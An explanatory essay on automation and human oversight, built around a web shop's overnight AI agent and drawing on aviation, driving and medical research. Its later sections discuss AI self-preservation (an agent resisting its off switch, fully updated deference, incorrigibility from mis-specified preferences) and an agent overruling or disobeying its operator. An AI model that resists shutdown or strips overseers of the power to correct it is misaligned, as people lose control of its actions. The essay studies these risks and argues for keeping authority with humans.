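The engineer can lack either awareness or skill without lacking the other. If she repaired the payment system by hand all week and then slept for four hours, she knows how to fix it but not what is wrong with it tonight. If she has watched the agent work all afternoon but hasn't diagnosed a payment fault herself for a year, she may know exactly what is happening but not what to do.

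| | Lost awareness | Lost skill |
|---|---|---|
| What is missing | Knowledge of tonight's events and what will happen next | The ability to diagnose and repair a fault |
| How it is likely to develop | Within minutes or hours | Over weeks, months or years |
| What can restore it | Time to look around, and a reliable account of events | Practice with feedback |
| How to test for it | Ask her what the system is doing now | Give her a fault in a rehearsal, with all the facts |

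An employer who confuses lost skills with missing information may choose the wrong remedy, such as a better log for someone who has forgotten how to repair the database, or training for someone who doesn't know what happened overnight. Many accidents and experiments involve both problems, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed.

### What happens when the automation fails

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested the loss of awareness directly. They had people choose routes in a navigation task. Some worked alone, and others had different amounts of help, up to full automation, from an expert system, a program that applies rules from human experts. The expert system then failed, and everyone had to decide alone.

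People with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. Those who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought this loss most likely came from a shift from active to passive processing. A person choosing a route has to compare the options, but can look at them without comparing them when a program chooses. People's workload ratings didn't vary consistently with the amount of automation, so the effect doesn't seem to come from some people being busier.

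The task was short and simple, and a delay in choosing a route is little evidence of how long an engineer needs to diagnose a payment fault. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments provided a broader test, and Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended it against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. DOA, or degree of automation, rises when a machine does more of a given step or also takes on later steps, such as choosing and carrying out an action. The "lumberjack effect", named for the way taller trees fall harder, is the idea that more automation helps while it works and hurts more when it fails.

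For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by each outcome, then compared the rankings. Kendall's τ, the correlation between two rankings, is 1 if they agree completely, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
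| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages fit the lumberjack effect, but the evidence is stronger for the benefit of automation than for its drawback. The result for awareness was only just statistically significant, and the result for workload just missed significance. Individual experiments also had conflicting results. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep people involved, awareness tended to rise as automation increased.

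Performance after a failure seemed to suffer much more when the machine went beyond analysing a situation and began choosing the action. In experiments that crossed this line, the correlation with performance after a failure was about −0.90. This would matter a lot for the night shift, because the agent chooses and carries out repairs instead of giving the engineer a list of likely causes. But only two of the six experiments that crossed the line measured performance after a failure, and both came from members of the team behind the meta-analysis. The explanation is plausible, since people remember better what they produce themselves, but two experiments are a weak basis for a design rule.

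### Does the effect hold for experts?

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Those four showed little consistent effect. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the findings might guide the design of simple work, but not of work that takes years to learn.

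They then published their own experiment, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed nuclear crews worked through realistic procedures in a full simulator, with four degrees of software support. The crews' awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the expected effects on workload and performance during a failure did not appear.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test:

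- The part that failed was a valve in the plant, while the software that supported the crew kept working.
- The awareness measure asked operators which readings were important, not what those readings currently were.
- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.
- Eight crews were too few to support a claim that there was no effect.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the failure.

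The point about awareness is the most damaging. An engineer can know that the payment provider's error rate is important without knowing that it has tripled since midnight. The crews also answered after the scenario had ended, when they could have already worked out what had happened. The point about the valve is weaker, and even another defender of the lumberjack effect has rejected it, since many real failures begin outside the software.

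The valve case is similar to some calls on the night shift. If the payment provider breaks, the agent still works and can help the engineer find the cause. If the agent itself has misdiagnosed the fault, its help may make things worse. More automation might therefore speed up the engineer's response to a broken provider but slow her response to the agent's own mistake.

Experts can also have trouble when they are out of the loop. In a set of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents linked to automation, 58% involved crews with problems of awareness or of being out of the loop. But the set leaves out all the flights on which a crew took over successfully, so it can't show how much automation raises the risk.

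Wickens and colleagues conclude that the question remains open for complex work, which seems right. The experiments may understate how hard it is to take over after a long absence. Many of them present several failures in one session, and people detect later failures better than the first. The participants had also been sitting in front of the system, whereas a person outside the loop may have been asleep in another building for hours.

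### Reacting quickly is not the same as understanding

Research on automated driving provides the most measurements of how fast people can take over. In a typical experiment, a car drives itself in a simulator while researchers distract the driver, and then a warning sounds. The takeover time runs from the warning, or from the event that prompted it, to the driver's first action, such as braking or turning the wheel.

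Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 such studies in 2019. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer when they held a phone or had been looking at another task. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when the warning used sound or vibration, and when they had already practised a takeover.

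A driver's first action shows that they noticed the warning, but not that the action was sensible. A driver can swerve within two seconds without knowing whether the next lane is empty. SA Technologies, a firm that specialises in situation awareness, similarly distinguishes in its slides between detecting a failure and understanding the state of the system.

In a 2017 experiment, Lu and colleagues measured how long people need to understand a traffic scene. They showed 34 people animated scenes lasting from 1 to 20 seconds and then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a map. People placed the cars more accurately after longer scenes, up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Their estimates of the other cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. An average takeover takes two or three seconds, so people have probably not worked out where the other cars are by then, let alone where they are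 going.

These figures are also limited as evidence about people who have been outside the loop. Many driving experiments use similar takeover scenarios, which may not cover the range of failures on real roads. It is unclear how much drivers disengage when a car only partly drives itself. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that earlier studies gave mixed results on both workload and glances away from the road.

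The order of events is the same in a web shop, though the timings in seconds don't apply. The engineer can authorise a repair almost as soon as she answers the phone, long before she knows whether it is the right one. An employer that measures only how quickly she responds will therefore overestimate how well she can take over. It would learn more by asking her, in a rehearsal, to explain the fault before she changes anything.

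### Two accidents

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and one of the two co-pilots took over. He repeatedly pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and then stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigator, found that the crew never identified the stall, although a warning sounded continuously for almost a minute. The captain, who had left to rest about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected, came back about a minute and a half after it did. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than three minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

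Both co-pilots were in their seats, so although people often cite the accident as a case of absent humans, it is better evidence about sudden takeovers and missing skill. The BEA found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude when the airspeed readings were unreliable, so they may never have had the skill they needed. The captain's position was more like the engineer's. He walked into a crisis that his colleagues couldn't explain, with instrument readings that were hard to reconcile, and had less than three minutes to work it out. Still, one captain's failure can't show how often a returning expert would succeed.

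During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. The system's software classified the Tornado as a missile, and the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry noted that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also blamed other factors, including overly broad classification criteria and a probable fault in the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly. An American review by the Defense Science Board found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software.

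The crew that fired at the Tornado was at its post and made the decision, so the case shows almost nothing about being outside the loop. It does show that a human decision adds little protection if the person has a minute to make it and no independent way to check what the machine reports. The engineer could end up in a similar position even if she has lost no skill. If the agent tells her that the latest update caused the double charges and asks whether to undo it, she can't check that diagnosis without the payment provider's records.

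### Are people losing skills to current AI?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced such a system. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

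A fall of six percentage points within months is worrying, but the study wasn't a randomised trial. The patients before and after may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't correct for, and the doctors may have had a heavier workload. The doctors might also have kept their skill but changed their habits. Someone used to seeing suspicious areas marked may search less carefully without the marks, and might recover quickly after a reminder. Lost awareness in the engineer's sense probably doesn't explain the fall, because the doctors did the whole examination themselves.

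Among programmers, the evidence that AI can prevent people from acquiring a skill is better than the evidence that it makes experts lose one. In a randomised experiment in 2026, Shen and Tamkin, two researchers working with Anthropic, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks. Within that group, people who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. But they chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain the scores.

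The quiz came right after a short task, so the experiment can't show what happens over years, but it supports Bainbridge's worry about the next generation. The shop's current engineer learned to repair servers before the agent arrived, while her successor may have to learn from the two faults a month that the agent can't handle.

Skills also don't all fade at the same rate. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots could still scan instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If this carries over to software, the engineer will become slow at working out which commands she needs long before she has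 trouble typing them.

### Regular practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or having them practise on a simulator if that was impractical. A crude simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but practising fast, precise reactions requires a realistic one. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to cover general problem-solving strategies as well as responses to known faults.

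Operators sometimes arrange their own practice. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She connected this with the value people place on knowing they could take over if they had to.

The case for practice is strong, but the studies of pilots and doctors mostly show the effects of too little practice rather than how much is enough. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that diagnosis needs more practice than routine commands. Each week, the engineer could diagnose two old faults on a copy of the shop before reading how the agent solved them. That would give her about 100 diagnoses a year on top of the 24 real ones. It would also make her less likely to choose the wrong repair after a call, so more calls would be worthwhile.

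Practice is easy to cut from a budget because a reliable agent makes it look unnecessary. Bainbridge thought it was perhaps the final irony that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most spending on training.

### Giving work back to people

Adaptive automation can respond to a person's workload, and it can also return some of the work to them during normal operation. It can do this on a timetable, in response to an event, or when the person's performance drops. The National Academies committee cites experiments in which mixing manual and automated periods reduced workload and improved engagement and performance. It cites only one study as evidence that this helps people retain their skills.

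The approach may do less for situation awareness. In one experiment the committee describes, the degree of automation mainly affected situation awareness, while the share of time under manual control mainly affected workload. If so, an hour of manual work in the afternoon will not make the engineer better informed at night. Letting her choose among repairs during that hour, while the agent only analyses the faults, should at least give her practice at the part of the job she doesn't do at night.

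The committee also distinguishes between systems that decide when to hand work back and systems that let the person decide. The few comparisons have generally favoured letting the person decide, who can then prepare for the change, though a busy person may not have time to make the switch. A sensible compromise for the shop is for the engineer to choose her practice periods and for the agent to remind her if she has skipped them for a month.

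Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that AI systems should sometimes give people tasks the systems could do themselves, so that people keep their skills, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork*. They accept that this is deliberately inefficient. Like Bainbridge, they argue that if AI takes all the routine work, the people who are formally responsible lose the experience they need to step in.

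Tomašev and colleagues have not tested this proposal, though the single study of skill retention gives it some indirect support. Its success would depend on which tasks the agent gives the engineer. If she gets only server restarts, she will be practising a skill she is unlikely to forget anyway. She needs to diagnose faults of varying difficulty whose causes are not obvious, and to find out afterwards whether she was right.

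The agent should also tell her which tasks are for practice. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing machine failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the machine. An agent that pretends to be stuck would create the same problem just when the engineer most needs to believe it. Practice tasks should come during working hours, and customers should not suffer because those repairs are slower.

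### Better handovers

The engineer also needs a good handover to learn what has happened since eleven. The best evidence on handovers comes from hospitals. In a 2014 study of nine American and Canadian children's hospitals, junior doctors learned a fixed format for passing patients to the next shift. It covered how ill each patient was, a summary, what needed to be done and what might go wrong, and the receiving doctor then repeated the main points. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30%. Other improvements may have contributed, since the study compared each hospital before and after the change, and so may the training that came with the format.

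Both parties in that study were doctors who were awake. The National Academies committee says research is still needed on how to rapidly rebuild a person's understanding of an AI system. It adds that making a system more transparent helps only once the person is paying attention to it.

Bainbridge also pointed out that people remember information better when they have had to think about what it means, so they may remember little from a display that is effortless to read. Repeating the main points, as in the hospital format, may help for this reason. If the fault leaves time, the agent could ask the engineer to state what she thinks is wrong before it accepts a command.

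A summary can help only if it leaves her enough time to act. Suppose she spends three of her fifteen minutes waking up and logging in, seven reading, three deciding and two acting. A summary that cuts the reading to three minutes brings the total to eleven. That is fast enough for a fault that does serious damage after twenty minutes, but far too slow for the update that double-charges customers and does all its harm in five.

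Bainbridge advised automating the first response in such cases. If a process is easy and cheap to shut down, it should shut down automatically. If it has to keep running and can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. If that isn't possible and failure would be unacceptable, the process should not be built. The shop is usually in the easier position, because the agent can switch off the checkout while the engineer finds out what went wrong.

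## When may the machine overrule the human, and the human the machine?

If a machine must respond before a person can, it may have to act against that person's last instruction. Suppose the engineer tells the shop's agent at eleven to keep the checkout open. If the agent switches it off at ten past three because customers are paying twice, it has overruled her. The best-known principle for designing automation seems to forbid this, because it gives the human the final say.

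### The case for human command

The principle comes from aviation. Its standard statement is *Aviation automation* (1997) by Charles Billings, a flight surgeon who became a NASA researcher. Sidney Dekker, who helped Billings with the book as his research assistant, restates the argument for air traffic management in *Human-centred automation for ATM* (2014).

The argument for keeping controllers in command is that the public will hold them responsible if two aircraft collide, and it is wrong to hold people responsible for something over which they lack full authority. Automation must therefore be a tool that controllers can overrule. To remain in command, they must be involved in the work, know what is going on and be able to monitor the automation, which must be predictable. The automation must also monitor the controllers, and each must have information about the other's intended actions.

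Dekker adds that Billings had seen systems that limited a controller's authority without the controller noticing. Billings considered this unsafe and a sign that the people who built and ran the systems did not trust the people who used them.

Between eleven at night and eight in the morning, the engineer is not involved or informed, and she monitors nothing. By Billings's standard, she is not in command of the shop then, even if her contract says she is.

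Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) challenge the principle in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*. Sheridan is the engineer who helped draw up the ten levels of automation. They point out that people overlook things, misread situations and run out of time, even when they understand what is happening. If a car's computer detects that the driver is braking late, they ask, should it do nothing because nobody has told it to act? They argue that safety sometimes requires the computer to start a takeover, which they call a machine-initiated trading of authority.

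The two positions rely on different halves of the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. Billings uses the first half to argue that a responsible person needs authority, while Inagaki and Sheridan use the second to argue that a person who can't act in time shouldn't be the only one with authority. Both arguments are sound, but they conflict when a person is responsible for something that happens too fast for them to act in time.

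### When should a car brake by itself?

Inagaki and Sheridan support their argument with a simple probability model. One car follows another, which may brake hard. The situation is either unsafe (U) or safe (S), and the driver is either braking (A, for action) or not (NA). Quotation marks show the computer's conclusion, which may be wrong. P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer detects a real danger, and P("U"|S) is the probability that it reports a danger when there is none.

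The computer first monitors the traffic. If it concludes that the situation is unsafe, it checks whether the driver is braking. If it concludes that the driver is not, it either brakes or sounds a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that errors in the two steps are independent, so the probability of getting both right is the product of the two probabilities. When the situation is unsafe and the driver is not braking, automatic braking prevents an accident with probability

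P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

A warning works only if the driver also responds to it, so its probability is

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(driver responds to the warning)

In a safe situation where the driver has no reason to brake, the computer intervenes wrongly with probability

P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA)

Inagaki and Sheridan give no numbers, so suppose, for illustration, that the computer recognises 95% of real dangers, recognises 98% of the times when the driver is not braking, and reports a danger in 1% of safe situations. Suppose also that drivers respond in time to 70% of warnings.

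| | Automatic braking | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of preventing an accident in a dangerous situation | 0.931 | 0.652 |
| Probability of a wrong intervention in a safe situation | 0.0098 | 0.0098 |
| Wrong interventions in 10,000 safe situations | 98 | 98 |

In this model, automatic braking always prevents at least as many accidents as a warning, because drivers respond to at most 100% of warnings. But dangerous situations are rare, so even a low error rate causes a lot of wrong braking. If there are 10,000 safe situations for each dangerous one, an error rate of 1% makes the car brake wrongly about 98 times for every 0.93 accidents it prevents.

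Whether the computer should have the authority to brake then depends on how much harm wrong braking does. Inagaki and Sheridan note that wrong braking could cause a rear-end collision, while a wrong warning is mostly an annoyance. If one wrong braking in a hundred caused a crash as bad as the one it was meant to prevent, automatic braking would cause 0.98 accidents for every 0.93 it prevented, and the car would be safer without it.

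To compare braking with a warning, let L be the loss from an accident and d the extra harm of a wrong braking over a wrong warning. For each dangerous situation, braking prevents 0.279 more accidents but causes 98 wrong brakings instead of 98 wrong warnings. Braking is better if 0.279L is greater than 98d, which means an accident must be more than about 351 times as bad as d. A serious crash easily meets that condition if a wrong braking only startles people.

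The formulas also show that better engineering would help most by lowering the false-danger rate. Cutting it from 1% to 0.01% would reduce the wrong brakings from 98 to about one, while raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would prevent only 0.04 more accidents per dangerous situation.

Waiting can cut the false-danger rate, because the computer has more information at the last moment than it had two seconds earlier. But Inagaki and Sheridan point out that waiting works badly for warnings, since the driver needs time to react. Waiting therefore favours a machine that acts by itself. The 70% response rate is also unlikely to last if 98 of every 99 warnings are false, because drivers will learn to ignore them.

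The model assumes that braking always works when the computer triggers it correctly. It also assumes that the driver's action is easy to recognise. That is reasonable for a brake pedal, but the computer may classify a driver who has chosen to steer round the obstacle as doing nothing.

The same arithmetic applies to the shop. Suppose the agent checks once a minute for double charges and switches off the checkout whenever it finds signs of them. In nine hours it makes 540 checks, so a false-danger rate of 1% would close the checkout wrongly about five times a night. If the employer requires two independent signs of trouble, each with a false-danger rate of 1%, the agent would close it wrongly about once every 18 or 19 nights. At that rate, the agent should probably have the authority to close the checkout, since the engineer can't respond within five minutes and reopening it is easy.

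### Stopping people from doing what they want

Automatic braking does something the driver has failed to do. Inagaki and Sheridan also consider the reverse case, in which the driver is about to do something dangerous, such as change lanes without noticing a faster car approaching from behind. The computer first has to detect that the driver intends to change lanes, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then check whether the lane is clear.

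If the machine concludes that the lane is not clear, it can sound a warning. Or it can make the steering wheel stiffer, so that the driver can still change lanes but has to push harder. Inagaki and Sheridan call this soft protection. Or it can ignore the driver's steering for a while, which they call hard protection.

Suppose the computer detects 90% of intended lane changes and 95% of approaching cars, and reports a car 1% of the time when the lane is clear. Suppose also that 70% of drivers give up the lane change after a warning and 85% when the wheel stiffens. These values are again only illustrative.

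| | Probability of preventing an accident | Probability of a wrong intervention when the lane is clear | Effect of a wrong intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.60 | 0.009 | The driver is annoyed |
| Soft protection | 0.73 | 0.009 | The driver has to push harder |
| Hard protection | 0.86 | 0.009 | The driver can't change lanes |

Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but its mistakes are the worst. They are also harder to avoid than with braking, because software can read a brake pedal directly but has to infer an intention. Engineers tend to accept false alarms to avoid missing a danger. Drivers also disagree about how close is too close, so no single threshold suits them all.

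Drivers in a simulator accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan describe these experiments, which Inagaki ran with Itoh and Nagai in 2007 and 2008. The computer made no errors, so the drivers were not reacting to false alarms. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want. Their solution is soft protection, which lets the driver take back authority.

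Regulators have mostly let the driver overrule the machine. The guidelines of Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, a long-running government programme, require that drivers can override an assistance system while it is acting (Inagaki, 2011, *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*). The EU regulation that made drowsiness warnings compulsory also requires new cars to have automatic emergency braking that the driver can override.

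Airliner makers have disagreed about whether pilots should be able to override the limits set by flight-control software. In normal operation, the Airbus A320's software prevents pilots from banking or pitching the aircraft beyond set limits, however much force they use. The McDonnell Douglas MD-11 let pilots exceed its limits by using more force. Hard limits protect against a panicking pilot, but they also give the designers, who are not on board, the final say in an emergency they may not have foreseen.

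The shop's agent can use either kind of protection against the engineer. Soft protection could mean that it blocks an update that has failed a test until she types a reason for releasing it. Hard protection could mean that nobody can delete the customer database without a second person's approval. Soft protection seems right for most updates, because the engineer often knows something that the tests don't cover. Hard protection makes sense where a mistake is irreversible and a delay does little harm.

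### Will people rely on it too much?

Japanese regulators also worried that drivers would stop watching the road if cars braked automatically. According to Inagaki, manufacturers therefore limited early systems to reducing the damage from a collision instead of preventing it.

Inagaki thinks the worry about overtrust and overreliance is less convincing for emergency systems than for everyday ones. Overtrust is a mistaken belief that a system is reliable, and overreliance is the decision to depend on it because of that belief. Drivers see adaptive cruise control work every day, so they have many chances to become too confident in it. Depending on it gives them time to relax or look for a turning, and they can usually step in if it does something unexpected. Most drivers hardly ever see emergency braking work, and it lasts only a few seconds. A driver who depends on it risks their life and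 gains nothing useful in that time.

This argument is plausible, but Inagaki doesn't test it. A driver might also look at a phone more often because the car has emergency brakes, and the benefit of looking at the phone is spread over the whole journey.

By Inagaki's criteria, the night shift is much more like cruise control than emergency braking. The engineer sees the agent's successful repairs every morning and gets a night's sleep by relying on it, so she is tempted to rely on it too much. But she lacks the main safeguard of cruise control, which is enough time to correct the system when it goes wrong. An agent that only switched off the checkout in an emergency would give her less reason to rely on it too much.

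### Three ways of dividing authority in the air

In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. The computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot. Its developers ranked its three goals in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots would switch off a system that interfered with low flying.

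The system waits until almost the last moment to intervene, which keeps false alarms rare, as the braking model would predict. Pilots can override it, so an alert pilot with a good reason to fly low keeps the final say. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his aircraft dived towards the ground until the system pulled it up. He couldn't override the system while unconscious, so for him the soft protection was as strong as hard protection would have been.

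The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor showed that the aircraft was close to a stall. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, one in Indonesia and one in Ethiopia. The crews could not keep control, and 346 people died. Indonesian investigators found that MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and that it acted again after the pilots corrected it, which they did more than twenty times on the Indonesian flight.

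Formally, the pilots had final authority, because they could counter MCAS with switches on the control wheel and cut the power to the motor it used. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. Pulling back on the control column stopped other automatic movements of the same surface, but not those made by MCAS. Boeing had also assumed that crews would recognise the problem and respond within seconds, but in both accidents several other alarms distracted them. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, but the aircraft was by then flying too fast for them to move the surface by hand. Twenty years earlier, Billings had objected to something very similar, a machine that limits its operator's authority without the operator knowing.

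The accidents also reveal a gap in the braking model, which counts each situation separately. A broken sensor reports a false danger continuously, not in 1% of situations, until someone replaces it or switches the system off. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree, acts only once each time it detects a high angle, and can't push the nose down further than the pilots can correct with the column. The shop's agent needs a similar limit. If the engineer reopens the checkout after the agent has closed it, the agent should not close it again on the same evidence.

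The third case concerns conflicting orders. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the 757's crew to descend. The controller could not see what TCAS had advised. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the 757's followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people on board.

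Any consistent rule would probably have prevented the collision. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended, and if both had obeyed only the controller, the Tupolev would have descended while the 757 stayed level. The German investigators found that the controller had noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev's crew had continued to descend against the TCAS advisory. They also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory international rules and procedures. The rules now clearly require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite.

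TCAS advice overrides a human controller's order only in the last seconds before a collision, when TCAS has better information than the controller and the units on the two aircraft coordinate their advice. A human pilot still normally flies the manoeuvre, and the controller directs the traffic at all other times.

In the shop, the equivalent danger is that the engineer wakes up and releases an old version of the payment software while the agent is repairing the current one. Each action might work alone, but together they could corrupt the records. The engineer and the agent need a rule for who goes first, and the agent has to show her what it is doing before her command takes effect.

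### Will an AI let people switch it off?

The human's power to overrule a machine depends on being able to stop it. Unlike a brake or a flight computer, an AI agent that pursues a goal might resist being switched off, because that would prevent it from reaching the goal.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017), which the Oversight Game builds on, models when an AI would choose to leave its off switch enabled. The AI can take a proposed action immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let a human allow the action or switch the AI off. It wants what is best for the human but is uncertain whether the action is good or bad for her.

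Suppose the engineer is at her desk, and the agent wants to release a repair that is worth $1,000 to her if it works and costs her $1,200 if it fails. The agent can release it immediately or let her decide. The table shows her expected value at different levels of the agent's confidence in the repair.

| | Agent is 60% sure | Agent is 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent releases the repair | $120 | $890 |
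| Agent switches itself off | $0 | $0 |
| Engineer decides and is never wrong | $600 | $950 |
| Engineer decides and is wrong 20% of the time | $384 | $748 |

If the agent is 60% sure and acts, it expects to gain $600 from good repairs and lose $480 from bad ones. If an infallible engineer decides, she blocks the bad repairs, so the agent avoids that loss. This is true in general. With U as the value of the action to the human,

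E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the expected value of letting a perfectly rational human choose, and the right side is the value of the best choice the AI can make alone. The two are equal only if the AI is already sure which choice is better. The AI leaves the switch alone because the human's decision gives it useful information.

The result is weaker when the human makes mistakes. An agent that is 60% sure does better by waiting unless the engineer is wrong more than 44% of the time, but one that is 95% sure does better by acting if she is wrong more than 6% of the time. The agent therefore has reason to accept the off switch only when it is uncertain enough about its own judgement and confident enough in hers.

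### Objections to the off-switch game

Overconfidence is an obvious problem. If the agent thinks it is 95% sure but is right only 60% of the time, it will ignore an engineer who is wrong 20% of the time. It expects to gain $142 by ignoring her, but this costs her $264 on average. Coding agents have judged their own repairs badly, so this is a serious objection to relying on the agent's uncertainty for safety.

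A related objection is that the AI's uncertainty may not last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once an AI has learned all it can from people about what they want, it learns nothing new from their instructions and has no further reason to let them stop it. That would do no harm if the AI had learned correctly. But *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) showed that an AI may stop obeying a shutdown command if its programmers have made a mistake in how it represents human preferences, which is when people would need the command to work.

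The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024) drops this assumption and finds that even an AI that shares the goals of a perfectly rational human will sometimes do best to avoid being switched off. An AI with evidence the human can't see may correctly expect her to make the wrong choice. Giving the two a limited way to communicate could even make the AI defer less. The engineer at ten past three also lacks the AI's evidence, since she has seen none of the night's events.

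The game assumes that the AI's goal is to do what is best for the human, which nobody can currently guarantee for an agent built on a language model. It shows that good intentions and uncertainty are enough to make an AI accept an off switch under certain conditions, but it doesn't show how to build an AI with those intentions.

### Should an AI obey orders it thinks are wrong?

People can also order the agent to do something, and sometimes their orders don't serve their own interests. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers what the human wants from all the orders it has received. The paper proves that the second robot can always do better when the human is imperfect and the robot's model of her is correct.

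To see why, suppose the engineer has to choose between repairs A and B for the same recurring fault, and the repair that suits her best never changes. Each time, she orders the right one with a probability of 80%. She has ordered A on four nights and now orders B. Each order multiplies the odds in favour of the repair she names by four, so if the two were equally likely at the start, the odds are now

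4⁴ ÷ 4 = 64 to 1

in favour of A. An obedient agent would install B, and would almost certainly be wrong.

However, she may have ordered B because the payment provider told her that afternoon about a change that makes A unsafe. If the agent's model can't represent that information, it will treat a good order as a mistake and confidently override it. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about can do worse than one that always obeys. A model with unnecessary features did less damage, because it made the robot more obedient.

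They also proposed that a robot check its model by obeying at first and counting how often it would otherwise have disobeyed. A good model should rarely lead to disobedience while the robot has seen few orders, so a high count suggests that the model is missing something. They concluded that robots might use judgement about when to obey but should err on the side of obedience.

Their mathematics doesn't determine how far to err, because that depends on how likely the model is to be wrong, which the agent can't estimate well. In the shop, the agent can usually avoid the choice by asking, "You chose A the last four times. Has something changed?" She has just given an order, so she is probably awake and can answer in a few seconds. Disobeying without asking is defensible only if the order would do serious harm before she could reply, and even then the agent should only delay carrying it out.

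### Who may change the limits?

In all these cases, either the human or the machine can overrule the other's action. Change authority is the separate right to alter how the two divide control, and there are good reasons to leave it with people even when they share control.

The best argument for letting a machine overrule a person is that the person is too slow. This applies to braking, pulling up and closing a checkout, but hardly ever to changing the rules about who may do these things. The engineer can take a day to decide whether the agent may issue refunds, and the delay will probably do little harm. Inagaki and Sheridan's model therefore supports giving machines some control authority in emergencies, but not the right to extend it. The F-16 system, for example, takes control for a few seconds under conditions that people have set, and it can't widen those conditions by itself.

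Another reason is that mistakes about limits are harder to correct than mistakes within them. If the agent wrongly closes the checkout, the engineer can reopen it. If the agent can also remove her permission to reopen it, the misjudgement that led it to close the checkout will also lead it to stop her from correcting the mistake. The off-switch game leads to a similar conclusion. A machine with a faulty model of what people want may see no reason to let them intervene, so their power to intervene shouldn't depend on its consent. In the shop, the employer can keep the agent's permissions in a separate system that the agent has no password for.

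Responsibility is another reason. If people are responsible for what the machine does, as Billings assumed, they need at least the authority to decide what it may do, even if they can't decide each action.

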